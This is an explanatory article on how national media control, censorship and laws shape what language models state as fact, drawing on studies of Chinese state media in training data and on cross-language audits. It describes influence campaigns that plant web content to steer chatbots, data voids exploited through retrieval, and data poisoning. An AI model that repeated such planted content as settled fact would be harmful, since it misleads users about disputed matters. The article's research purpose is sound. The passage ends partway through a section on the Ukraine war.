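# How National Information Environments Shape What Language Models Treat as Settled Fact

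## How a country's media and laws can reach a model's answers

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing which piece of text tends to come next, then uses this to produce text one small piece at a time. People chat with these models through products such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and ask them about history, politics and the news. Governments dispute the answers to some of those questions. A state position is a government's official answer to a disputed question, such as Russia's claim that Crimea is Russian or Ukraine's claim that it is Ukrainian. Governments can affect a chatbot's answers by owning or censoring news outlets, which changes the text the model learns from or looks up, and by writing the laws that govern the company that builds it.

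Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, distinguish government power over developers from government influence on the text used to train models. They say public debate has focused on the first channel, through ownership and regulation. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, most of the concern was about the Chinese government's power over the developer. They argue that the second channel had gone unnoticed and that it affects American models too.

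### From web pages to a chatbot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of an AI system into stages. Developers first collect and clean text, much of it from the open web. In the next stage, pretraining, the model is given a passage and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the correct token becomes slightly more probable next time. After billions or trillions of examples, the result is a base model, which continues any text in a way that resembles the text it learned from.

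A state can influence a model's training data without any contact with the developer. Suppose a language has 100 web pages on what happened to Crimea in 2014, of which 50 use the word "rejoined" and 50 use "annexed". A model that learned from these pages alone would use the two words about equally often. If a government publishes 150 more pages with "rejoined", that word's share rises to 200 in 250, or 80%. If censors instead delete 40 of the "annexed" pages, the share rises to 50 in 60, or 83%. Real models generalise across topics and languages and do not simply count phrases, but this example shows why deleting text can matter as much as adding it. Waight and colleagues treat propaganda and censorship as twin powers for this reason.

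Flooding works best in languages with little other text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched a large collection of web text used for pretraining and found that state media, including independent public broadcasters, supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages but only 0.2% of the Chinese pages, because Chinese has much more other writing. Counting pages from official sites misses text republished elsewhere. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of Waight's co-authors, describes how the same phrasing passes through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the general background.

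Laws can narrow the range of views in a model's training data. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, most Russian-language web content is produced under Russian law. The surviving text leans towards one state-endorsed view on subjects where that law suppresses the alternatives. The model's developers therefore filter Russian-language data more heavily than the rest, citing decisions by Latvia's media regulator to restrict access to domains linked to Russian state-controlled media. This choice is defensible, but it also means that a second government's judgement influences what counts as propaganda.

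Post-training turns a base model, which does not yet answer questions dependably, into an assistant. Developers give the model sample answers to imitate, then reward the outputs that human raters or automatic checks prefer and penalise the others. At this stage they can train it to decline a subject, repeat an official formula or set out several views. A government can influence these choices by binding developers in law, as China does with its content rules. A company can also slant answers for its own reasons, without government involvement. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a specific political topic.

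The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such a system may have a filter that blocks certain questions or answers. A state can require a filter while leaving the model's weights unchanged. Anyone who downloads the weights and runs them privately may then get an answer that the official app would block. Tests of an app and tests of its underlying model can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

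Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they search the web when a user asks a question and give the model the documents they find to help it write its answer. A state that could not influence a model's pretraining may therefore still reach its answers by publishing a page now. The easiest targets are data voids, which the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) explains as topics with little or no mainstream coverage. If only Kremlin-aligned sites have written about an alleged event, a search for it returns those sites. Laws against particular outlets do not necessarily prevent this. The European Union blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, yet most chatbots still give users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation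 described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

A model can also pick up answers from another model through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If those outputs include answers about territory or war, the student can learn those too. A model's country of origin is therefore an incomplete guide to where its answers came from.

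### Planned and unplanned influence

A government can influence a model through any of these routes without considering AI at all. Most state media address citizens or foreign readers, but web crawlers collect the pages anyway. Waight and colleagues compare the effect to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text to corrupt a model, but add that it can happen without such intent. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same researchers write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence model output in the past, though they expect attempts in future.

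Publishers with no interest in propaganda can also strengthen it by opting out of web crawling. Li and colleagues sorted the state media pages in English web crawls by whether the government controls the outlet's editorial line. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of those pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The final jump, from roughly 60%, happened mainly because editorially independent outlets opted out of crawling far more than controlled ones did. These figures use the outlets' 2025 labels for every year; with 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%. All state media together made up well under 1% of the English pages, so the shift occurred within a small category.

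Recent reports describe deliberate attempts to influence chatbots' answers. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) report on leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under American, British and EU sanctions. Its "Project 2026" called for a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and sham think tanks to shape how both people and chatbots interpret political issues. Democracies do this too. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that an American advertising firm runs with Israeli government money. The site published more than 100 articles in under a month, each with a question as its headline, and includes a file that makes it easier for language models to read. The firm has disclosed its work to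 the US Department of Justice, as the law on foreign agents requires. Both reports document plans and spending, but neither shows that a chatbot's answer changed.

Deliberate campaigns may account for the smaller part of this influence. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) recorded which sources four AI search assistants cited during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Citations of hostile-state sources did not increase before the vote. Openly Russian state media and institutions dominated them, while the covert pro-Russian Pravda network accounted for only 1%. The researchers attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose sources. The lack of an increase does not rule out a campaign that had run at a constant level for years, but the covert network's tiny share is consistent with their conclusion.

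### Asserting, attributing and refusing

A model treats a claim as settled fact when it states the claim without naming who holds it or mentioning that anyone disputes it. The following three answers to the question "Which country does Crimea belong to?" are invented. The first states a claim as fact: "Crimea is part of Russia, which it rejoined in 2014." The second attributes the competing claims: "Russia has governed Crimea since 2014 and claims it; Ukraine, backed by a UN General Assembly majority, regards it as Ukrainian territory." The third is a refusal: "I can't discuss this topic. Please ask me something else."

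"Crimea is Ukrainian territory under Russian occupation" would also be an assertion, like the first answer, because the definition depends on an answer's form and not on whether its claim is true. The definition also covers claims implied by a single word. In the articles that Li and colleagues compared, Russian state outlets wrote in English that the peninsula "rejoined" Russia, and Ukrainian ones that Russia "annexed" it. A model asked only about Crimea's tourist season can take a side by using either verb.

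### Which disputes evidence can settle

A model should answer many questions with a plain assertion, including some that governments dispute. Evidence can settle some kinds of questions more fully than others.

| Kind of question | Example | What evidence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or historical event | Did Russian troops help to take control of Crimea before the referendum of March 2014? | Settle it, given enough records and witnesses |
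| Count or estimate | How many people voted in that referendum? | Narrow the range, and settle the number if a trustworthy count exists |
| Cause or responsibility | Who is to blame for the war in Ukraine? | Establish who did what and when, and sometimes why; the division of blame also needs a moral standard |
| Legal status | Which state is sovereign over Crimea? | Establish who governs and what treaties and votes provide; the rest depends on which legal authority counts |
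| Contested label | Is China an autocracy? | Settle it only after people agree on a definition |

The first example shows that a state position can be false and can change. Vladimir Putin denied in March 2014 that Russian troops were involved, then acknowledged their involvement that April. In early April, giving both positions equal weight would have been less accurate than stating that the troops were there.

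The two sides may agree on most of the facts in a dispute over legal status. Li and colleagues observe that Russian media stress who controls the territory, while Ukrainian media stress whose sovereignty other states recognise. Disputes over labels are similar. When Waight and colleagues trained a small model on Chinese government-scripted news and asked it whether China is an autocracy, its output described China as a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy". More facts about Chinese institutions would not refute that answer on its own terms, because it uses "democracy" in a different sense. If an autocracy is defined as a state whose rulers cannot lose power in a competitive election, evidence can answer the question.

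Everyday questions often mix matters of record with matters of interpretation. One example is "Who invented radio?" Alexander Popov demonstrated a receiver in St Petersburg in 1895, and Guglielmo Marconi applied for a British patent in 1896. Those facts are on record, but whether either man was the inventor depends on what counts as inventing radio. Similarly, any numerical answer to the Hanover Institute headline "How Much Palestinian Land Has Israel Taken?" depends on a starting date, a boundary and a view of what counts as taking. An answer can get every figure right and still adopt one government's view on the matters of interpretation. What a neutral answer would be is a separate problem, since people mean several things by neutrality.

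### Two hypotheses and what they predict

Researchers look for state influence by comparing answers to the same question. A language gap is the difference between one model's answers in two languages. A developer gap is the difference between answers in the same language from models built in different countries.

The first hypothesis is that state positions enter through training text. It predicts language gaps even in models whose developers have no tie to the state, because a model prompted in a language tends to draw more heavily on what it learned from text in that language. What a model learns in two languages stays most separate when they share few tokens, as Chinese and English do. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data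 and largely confined to one country. The hypothesis also predicts that developer gaps should be small when developers in different countries train on much the same web pages.

The second hypothesis is that the developer's jurisdiction matters most, because companies use post-training and filters to build in what their home government requires or prefers. If so, answers should differ between developers in every language, including English, and change little when the user switches language. Refusal rates should also differ sharply on the subjects that the law covers.

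Neither gap is conclusive evidence of its cause. A Chinese company may train on more Chinese text than an American one, so training text alone could produce a developer gap. Post-training could produce a language gap if a company does most of it in one language. Writers in a language may also favour their own country without any prompting from its government. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that warring states spread their accounts into the languages of third countries, so a gap between two languages may not come from the governments of the places where people speak them. The absence of a gap also proves little. If a company translated every question into English without users seeing it, the language gap would vanish even though the model had been trained on state-influenced text.

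A more direct test is to compare a model before and after post-training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven pairs of base and finished models, asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented incidents. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral, and in six of the seven pairs post-training moved the answers towards the side associated with the developer's country or region. This favours the jurisdiction hypothesis, or at least the developer's part in it, but does not show whether a law, a company policy or the raters' own opinions caused the shift. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the base models may have leanings that a multiple-choice question fails to bring out. *PowerBench* (2026), which tested how 24 models respond to requests that would shift power between countries, started from the same hypothesis that bias would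 follow the developer's country, but its results did not support it.

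## State media in training data and what it does to a model

If state positions reach models through training text, text expressing those positions should appear in the training data, and training on it should change a model's answers. Waight and colleagues tested both predictions with Chinese media in the first three of six studies in their May 2026 *Nature* paper. China suits this test because its government sends newspapers scripts to print, so researchers can look for the same wording elsewhere.

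The researchers define state-coordinated media as news text that a government scripts or selects, wherever it appears. They had two collections of it. The first holds 530,694 articles from Chinese party and commercial newspapers, published from 2012 to 2022. Some of the researchers had earlier traced these articles to central government directives. The second holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine and carries approved news. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department, which both restricts and promotes news coverage.

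### Matching web pages to government scripts

Commercial developers keep the details of their training data secret, so the researchers searched an open dataset, CulturaX. Its text comes from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages and one of the largest sources of training text. The Chinese part of CulturaX has about 189 million documents, each from one web page.

To find copied text, the researchers split each document into overlapping runs of five words and compared documents using cosine similarity. If no run repeats within a document, the score is the number of runs two documents share, divided by the square root of the product of the number of runs in each. Two texts of 100 runs each that share 20 runs score 20/√(100 × 100) = 0.2. A web page with 400 runs, because adverts and menus surround the article, would have to share 40 runs with a 100-run text to reach the same score.

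The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match, a cut-off they chose after two research assistants had judged a sample of pairs. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw signs of copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. Both figures rose at higher scores.

Most matched pages shared only some passages with a state article, and many combined several unrelated items. Twenty consecutive runs cover just 24 words, so in a short text one copied sentence can be enough for a match. A page that quotes an official statement to criticise it could also match. The results therefore measure how far state wording has spread, not how many pages support the government.

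Over 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, matched state wording. The share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among pages containing keywords for political leaders and institutions, such as Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong or the Party Congress, while pages about football or the weather stayed close to the overall rate. A model can therefore learn much more about China's rulers from state wording than the overall rate suggests.

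When the researchers matched the text of Wikipedia articles in the same way as the state articles, 0.13% of CulturaX documents matched, compared with 1.64% for the state articles. State text was therefore about 12 times as common as Wikipedia text. The paper also notes that about 41 times as many documents matched state articles as came from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but that comparison is less fair because it counts state text copied anywhere on the web and Wikipedia pages from only one site.

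The researchers checked for 3,383 mainland news sites, but only 12% of the matching pages came from a website they could identify as belonging to the Chinese government or a Chinese news outlet. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, and one for reading fiction. Some matches come from outlets that have to carry the scripts, but the researchers think more come from standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet.

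The researchers traced 12% of this text to government and news sites, so a developer who blocked every known official site would leave most of it in place. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers' lists of sites may be incomplete.

The true share of state-influenced text is probably higher than 1.64%, because the two collections cover only part of what the government controls. Adding 7.2 million articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of the main nightly television news produced more matches, with the same concentration on political subjects. It also produced more matches on football and the weather, since those outlets carry ordinary news too.

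### What commercial models have memorised

CulturaX shows what text a developer could easily have used, but it doesn't show what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on. For evidence about those companies' models, the researchers relied on memorisation. A model trained on the same passage many times can sometimes reproduce it almost word for word. If a model correctly completes a long and distinctive phrase, it has probably trained on that phrase, because there are usually many other ways to finish the sentence.

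Language models rarely memorise their training text. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, a relatively small model, could reproduce about 1% of its training data, and the rate rises with a model's size and with repetition of the text. Because randomly chosen passages would have produced few matches, the researchers used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, had it generate the most probable continuation, and compared the result with the real ending.

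They measured the difference as edit distance (the number of characters one must add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other) divided by the length of the longer text. They counted an ending as memorised if the result was below 0.4, which allows up to seven changes in a 20-character ending.

The researchers tested five models in January 2025: GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. Each model completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. With a stricter cut-off of 0.2, the rates fell by about half. All five models are now old, but the researchers report that they replicated the result on the newest models available when the paper came out.

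A model that is good at Chinese will complete some stock phrases anyway, so the researchers compared these rates with those for another set of 20-word phrases, chosen in the same way from web pages with little or no overlap with state articles. The models completed the state phrases at least as often as these common web phrases. The results were similar for 30-word phrases, except that GPT-3.5 completed the state phrases slightly less often.

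Official Chinese is formulaic, however, so the state phrases might simply have been easier to guess. The researchers checked this by calculating the entropy of each ten-word opening, a measure of how unpredictable its ending is:

H(X) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the share of cases in which the opening X continues with xᵢ. If an opening always has the same ending, its entropy is zero. If it has two equally common endings, its entropy is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The researchers estimated these shares from about 9.5 million CulturaX documents. The median entropy was 0.836 for the state phrases and 0.00241 for the comparison phrases. Only one ending appeared for 44% of the comparison openings and 6.47% of the state openings. The models completed the state phrases at least as often as the comparison phrases, even though the state phrases were harder to guess.

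Waight and colleagues think it more likely that governments make newspapers repeat the same wording, but their own counts complicate this explanation. In the CulturaX sample, the typical comparison opening appeared 3,469 times, while the typical state opening appeared only 89 times. Commercial developers may have filtered out much of the repetitive web text before training. Several of the comparison phrases are website disclaimers, such as statements that reprinting an article does not mean endorsing it, which developers have good reason to remove.

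The researchers also tested whether the models could reproduce whole passages. They took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on a single day, chose three consecutive sentences from each at random, and gave the models the first half. The models reproduced the second half of 37 different passages, and Claude Opus reproduced 26 of them. Some of these are weak evidence of memorization, such as Xi's message of condolence after the 2020 explosion in Beirut, because his messages after other disasters use nearly the same words. A report on China's interest rate cut of May 2015 is stronger evidence, because GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus continued it in almost the original wording and with the correct new rates of 5.1% for loans and 2.25% for deposits.

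This is good evidence that the models trained on text from state-coordinated articles, but it does not show how much. The researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise, so a completion rate of 10% does not mean that state media makes up 10% of the training data. A model that can complete a slogan from its first half also does not necessarily favour the government when a user asks an ordinary question.

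### Training a model on scripted news

The best way to measure how state media affects a model's answers would be to train a large model twice from scratch, once with state media and once without, but that would be too expensive for a university team. Waight and colleagues instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights that anyone can download, on Chinese text. Llama 2 had trained on very little Chinese and probably almost no Chinese state-coordinated media, so any effect of the new text would be easier to see.

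They trained three versions of the model, each on a different set of text. Comparing them helps separate the effect of government scripting from that of Chinese news, or of Chinese text in general. The table summarizes each version's answer to one question, asked in Chinese at the end of training.

| Text added | How the researchers chose it | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original model | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
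| General Chinese web pages | Random CulturaX pages with little or no overlap with state articles, similar in length to the scripted articles | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted news | Articles from state-controlled newspapers, similar to the scripted ones in broad topic, year and length | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | Newspaper articles traced to government directives | No, it is a democratic country |

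The researchers trained each version on 64,000 passages of up to 512 tokens and saved a copy after every 6,400. They then gave every copy and the original model the same short post-training on 6,706 sample instructions and answers, mostly in English, so that each could respond to questions. They asked each copy 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and GPT-4o judged whether the copy's answer or the original model's was more favourable to China.

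The copy's win rate is the share of questions on which its answer was the more favourable, and 50% means no difference. After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the win rate for questions in Chinese was almost 80%. The other two sets of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. Some of the shift therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, but scripted articles have a larger effect than other state-controlled news on similar subjects. The topic categories were broad, such as business and finance, so the two sets of news still differed somewhat in content.

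None of the three sets consisted of independent Chinese-language journalism. Even the unscripted articles came from government-controlled newspapers, so the experiment can show what scripting adds to controlled news but cannot compare controlled news with free news. It therefore probably underestimates the effect of state control.

All four answers in the table present a claim as settled fact, without mentioning that people disagree or that the answer depends on what "autocracy" means. Training on either kind of news replaced one unattributed claim with its opposite. A user who saw only one answer would have no sign of where it came from.

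Single answers can mislead, though, and the evidence for an effect is the average over 144 questions. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair and just, the version trained on scripted news answered that they are, and that the government severely punishes misconduct. The version trained on general web pages also answered that they are, and added that China has a multi-party system. The version trained on unscripted news gave the most critical answer, mentioning that candidates need government approval.

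A win rate also does not measure how large a change is, since a model could win 80% of its comparisons through small differences in tone. As a check, GPT-4o rated each answer on its own as positive or not about its subject. The share of positive answers about China rose more after training on scripted news than after training on either of the other two sets.

The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the added articles, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in English also shifted, but less. This pattern matches the prediction that training text will produce gaps between languages. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China.

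### Whether the result applies to commercial models

An anonymous reviewer, whose report *Nature* published with the paper, doubted that the experiment represents commercial models. Commercial developers train much larger models on text from many sources. State media is a small fraction of that text and appears alongside neutral and critical writing. Waight and colleagues trained a fairly small model on almost nothing but propaganda, so the reviewer thought it unsurprising that its answers moved in that direction.

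Two features of the experiment strengthen this objection. Llama 2's lack of Chinese training text made it a clean starting point but left little to offset the new articles. The same number of examples may have a much smaller effect on a frontier model that has already trained on a large amount of Chinese. The order of training also matters, because models tend to retain more of what they trained on recently, and the scripted news came after the rest of the pretraining text. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

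The researchers agreed with the reviewer that the experiment is only suggestive, but disputed that state text is a small fraction where it matters, since it makes up a fairly large part of the CulturaX text on leaders and institutions. This is a good point, because a model's answer to a question about Xi Jinping will depend mostly on text about him. But even a 24% share is far below the 100% used in the experiment.

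They also replied that their training text was not uniform, because it included unscripted news and general web pages. This does not answer the objection, because each version was trained on only one of the three sets, and the version with the win rate of almost 80% was trained only on scripted news.

The researchers' remaining reply was that they did the post-training after training on the scripted news, as a company would with a commercial model. However, a few thousand general instructions in English are a weak substitute for a company's post-training. When the researchers translated the instructions into Chinese, the scripted news had less effect. A company that does extensive post-training in Chinese might reduce the effect much further.

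The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to one model. Llama 3.1 8B is newer but smaller than the original model, so it remains unclear how the effect depends on model size. A closer test would mix scripted news into ordinary Chinese text at realistic proportions and train models of several sizes on it.

Even a small share of the training data can matter in principle. Replying to another reviewer, the researchers pointed to studies of data poisoning in which less than 3% of the training data caused large changes in behaviour. Unlike newspaper articles, though, poisoned data is designed to change a model. The experiment establishes that scripted news can make a model more favourable to China's government, but the size of the effect in a commercial model remains unknown. For evidence about commercial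 models, Waight and colleagues rely on separate tests that compare the models' answers to the same questions in different languages.

### Text that censorship removes

Matching and memorisation detect only text that exists, so they miss pages that censors deleted or that people never dared to write. In Good Authority, the same researchers write that when a country bans its media from criticising the government, the training data may be less critical too.

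Their training experiment gives one indirect hint of this. Training on the general web pages made answers about China more favourable, even though those pages had little overlap with state articles. The absence of critical pages could explain this, but so could the sincere opinions of people who write in Chinese.

Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, two of Waight's coauthors, studied missing text in 2021. They compared Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, with Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks but does not censor, by training word embeddings on each. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Terms connected with democracy, freedom and collective action had very different associations in the two encyclopedias. The two also have different contributors, so the comparison cannot separate the effect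 of censorship from that of who was writing. The choice of source still matters for today's models. According to Waight and colleagues, Baidu's sites, which include news and forums as well as the encyclopedia, supply about two and a half times as many CulturaX pages as Chinese Wikipedia does.

Researchers could measure the effect of missing text directly by training two copies of a model on the same data, but removing the critical pages from one copy's data, and then comparing their answers. The experiment with scripted news did not measure this effect because it only added text.

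*TildeOpen LLM* describes filtering Russian text to address the same problem. Filtering can reduce the share of one-sided pages, but it cannot add the pages that Russian law kept off the web. A developer would have to find other accounts elsewhere, for example in writing by Russians abroad or in translation.

The training experiment by Waight and colleagues covers only Chinese media, so it cannot show whether Russian or Iranian state news would have an effect of similar size. Researchers could test this with the dataset that Li and colleagues built, which contains 118 million state media articles from 136 countries.

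### When an institution's text has most influence

According to Waight and colleagues, state media strongly influences a model when there is a large volume of it, its phrasing is consistent, and its language is scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country. Consistent phrasing matters because each repetition makes the same next words more probable, whereas varied wordings of the same idea spread the effect over many possible continuations. The language matters because it affects how much other text competes with state media. Writers in many countries use Spanish, for example, so no single government controls most Spanish text about its own politics.

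China clearly meets the conditions on volume and phrasing. Chinese is also used mostly in one country, but it is not scarce online. If these are the right conditions, a government that controls the press in a smaller language could influence answers in that language more, with far less text.

The researchers tested the language condition on a nonpolitical subject, the ages at which children should receive vaccines. Health authorities in different countries publish different schedules. The researchers collected 1,128 recommendations for individual doses from 59 countries, then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be for each dose. The questions did not name the country.

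For the 487 doses on which a country's schedule differs from the American one, the models were more likely to give the national answer when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in that country. GPT-4o gave the national answer an estimated 8% of the time for a country with 60% of the language's speakers, and 16.8% for a country with 98%. This is a correlation, and the countries also differ in wealth and in how much their health authorities publish online, but it is in the direction the language condition predicts.

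For vaccine doses where the national schedule differs from the American one, the models gave the American age from 50.8% of the time (Claude Opus) to 68.8% (GPT-4). A parent who asked in the local language was therefore more likely to get the official American answer than their own health ministry's.

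## The same model asked in different languages

When researchers ask one model the same question in two languages, the weights, the developer and the developer's home government stay the same. A consistent difference between the answers must therefore be related to the language. If state media has shaped the Chinese text a model learned from, its Chinese answers should favour the Chinese government more than its English answers do.

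This method measures only the difference between a model's answers in two languages. If a model's Chinese answers are more favourable to China than its English answers, the Chinese training text may be flattering, the English text may be hostile, or both. English is a convenient point of comparison because it dominates the training data, but it isn't necessarily neutral.

### Questions about China

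Waight and colleagues first ran this test on GPT-3.5 in November 2023, after publicly registering their plan. They asked 70 questions about Chinese politics and 191 that were not about China, each in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants who knew Chinese politics compared the two answers to each question and chose the one that reflected better on its subject.

An assistant who saw one answer in Chinese and the other in English would know which was which. The researchers therefore picked one of the two languages at random for each pair and translated the answer that was in the other language. If translation makes a text sound warmer, the effect should roughly cancel out, because each language's answer was translated about half the time.

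For questions about China, 75.3% of the assistants' choices went to the answer the model had originally given in Chinese. For the other questions the figure was 52.8%, which is no different from guessing. The assistants had to guess when two answers seemed equally favourable, so 75% could result even if only half the pairs differed, as long as those differences were clear enough for everyone to agree.

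The researchers then used judge models to compare answers from four commercial models to 828 prompts about six countries. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The gap was wider in each company's larger model. The researchers checked the judge models' choices against human labels, and correcting for the errors barely changed the results.

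On questions about the United States and Britain, neither the Chinese nor the English answers were clearly more favourable. On Russia and North Korea, the Chinese answer was more favourable between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time, depending on the model. Friendly coverage of both governments in Chinese state media could explain this, although some Chinese writers may also sincerely sympathise with them. Chinese writers' pride in their own country would not explain a more favourable account of North Korea.

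Questions that researchers write may not resemble what people ask, so in their fifth study Waight and colleagues used real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. They took 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share, and 130 questions from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. The four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. People who share their conversations are not typical of all users, but the questions from the two Chinese sites gave a similar result.

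In a sample of Chinese speakers' political conversations from WildChat, half the users wanted text for school essays or work tasks, and only 30% were looking for information or opinions. A slanted answer can therefore end up in a user's essay or report without readers knowing that a model wrote it.

In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) looked for signs that models had learned from text that remained after censorship, including writers' self-censorship. Such models become less likely to express views that censors routinely prohibit, an effect they call censorship bias. They built a classifier that distinguishes censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy, used it to test the most popular models of the time, and found evidence of the bias in all of them. This finding complements the favourability tests, because a model can leave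 out prohibited views without praising anyone. However, the classifier may also pick up other differences between the two sets of text, such as who wrote them.

### Newer models and the problem of refusals

The models in the *Nature* paper were out of date by the time it appeared. *Model Audit*, which the researchers published on their website, repeated the comparison on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. After two years of development, all nine still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

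The repeat left out every question that a model refused in either language. In the original comparison, a refusal went to the judge model like any other answer and usually lost to a substantive reply. A model that refused more often in English would therefore have seemed more favourable to China in Chinese, even if its actual answers were identical. Leaving out refusals fixes this but creates a smaller problem, since the questions that models refuse are probably among the most sensitive. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts in at least one language, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%.

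DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows that a model can have a small language gap without being balanced. Its Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons, because the English answers were already strongly favourable. In English, it described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official Chinese phrase. Judged only by the language gap, this model would rank among the least affected. *Cross-Model Audit*, another part of the website, therefore compares different models' answers in the same language.

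### Press freedom in 37 countries

The result could be peculiar to China, so in their sixth study Waight and colleagues extended the test to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. One country's media is more likely to dominate what a model learns in such a language. The 70% rule also excludes widely shared languages, so the study covers no Arabic-speaking country, and Russia is missing too.

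For each country, the researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions about its political system, institutions and leaders, once in English and once in the national language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, on which Sweden and Estonia score well and Vietnam and Turkmenistan score badly. Where the press was less free, the answers in the national language were more favourable relative to the English ones.

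Part of this pattern comes from the freer countries. Claude's answers about them were about equally favourable in English and the national language, but some of the other results were less favourable in the national language. The researchers cite evidence that competition between news outlets can increase demand for negative stories, so the link between press freedom and favourability may reflect criticism by journalists in free countries as well as praise by state media elsewhere.

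The researchers then changed parts of the test to see whether the pattern would survive:

- **Other subjects.** When they asked about the United States and China instead of the language's own country, the pattern mostly disappeared. Languages of countries with less press freedom did produce somewhat kinder answers about China.
- **Other comparison languages.** Replacing English with Spanish or Chinese gave similar results, except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the comparison language. The pattern is therefore not just a product of how English-language writers describe foreign governments.
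- **Other measures of media freedom.** Five indicators from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, gave broadly the same result. The link was weaker for governments' technical capacity to censor, which makes sense because a country such as Haiti has little capacity to censor but also limited media freedom.

Questions about named leaders produced much smaller differences, especially in the Claude models. The researchers attribute this to Claude's reluctance to judge politicians. The choice of leaders may also have mattered, because in most countries half of them were opposition politicians, whom state media has little reason to praise.

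The researchers repeated this study on newer models in *Cross-National Audit* and again found more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Refusal rates varied much more than in the China test, from 2.5% of prompts for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In Good Authority, the researchers single out GPT-5.5 as showing the pattern clearly, so the pattern does not depend on a high refusal rate.

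The sixth study, which compares 37 countries, found a correlation but cannot establish by itself that state control is the cause. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from freer ones in wealth, education and how much their citizens publish online. The China experiments do make state control a plausible explanation.

### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

The language of a question about a war could in principle change which side a model's answers favor. Maxim Chupilkin of the University of Oxford tested this in September 2026 for *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*. He asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with twenty statements about the Russia–Ukraine war, in 112 languages. He ran every combination ten times, which produced 67,200 scores.

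The statements form ten pairs. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement blames NATO's expansion for much of the war, while the pro-Ukrainian statement blames Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Chupilkin calculated a balance for each language:

balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

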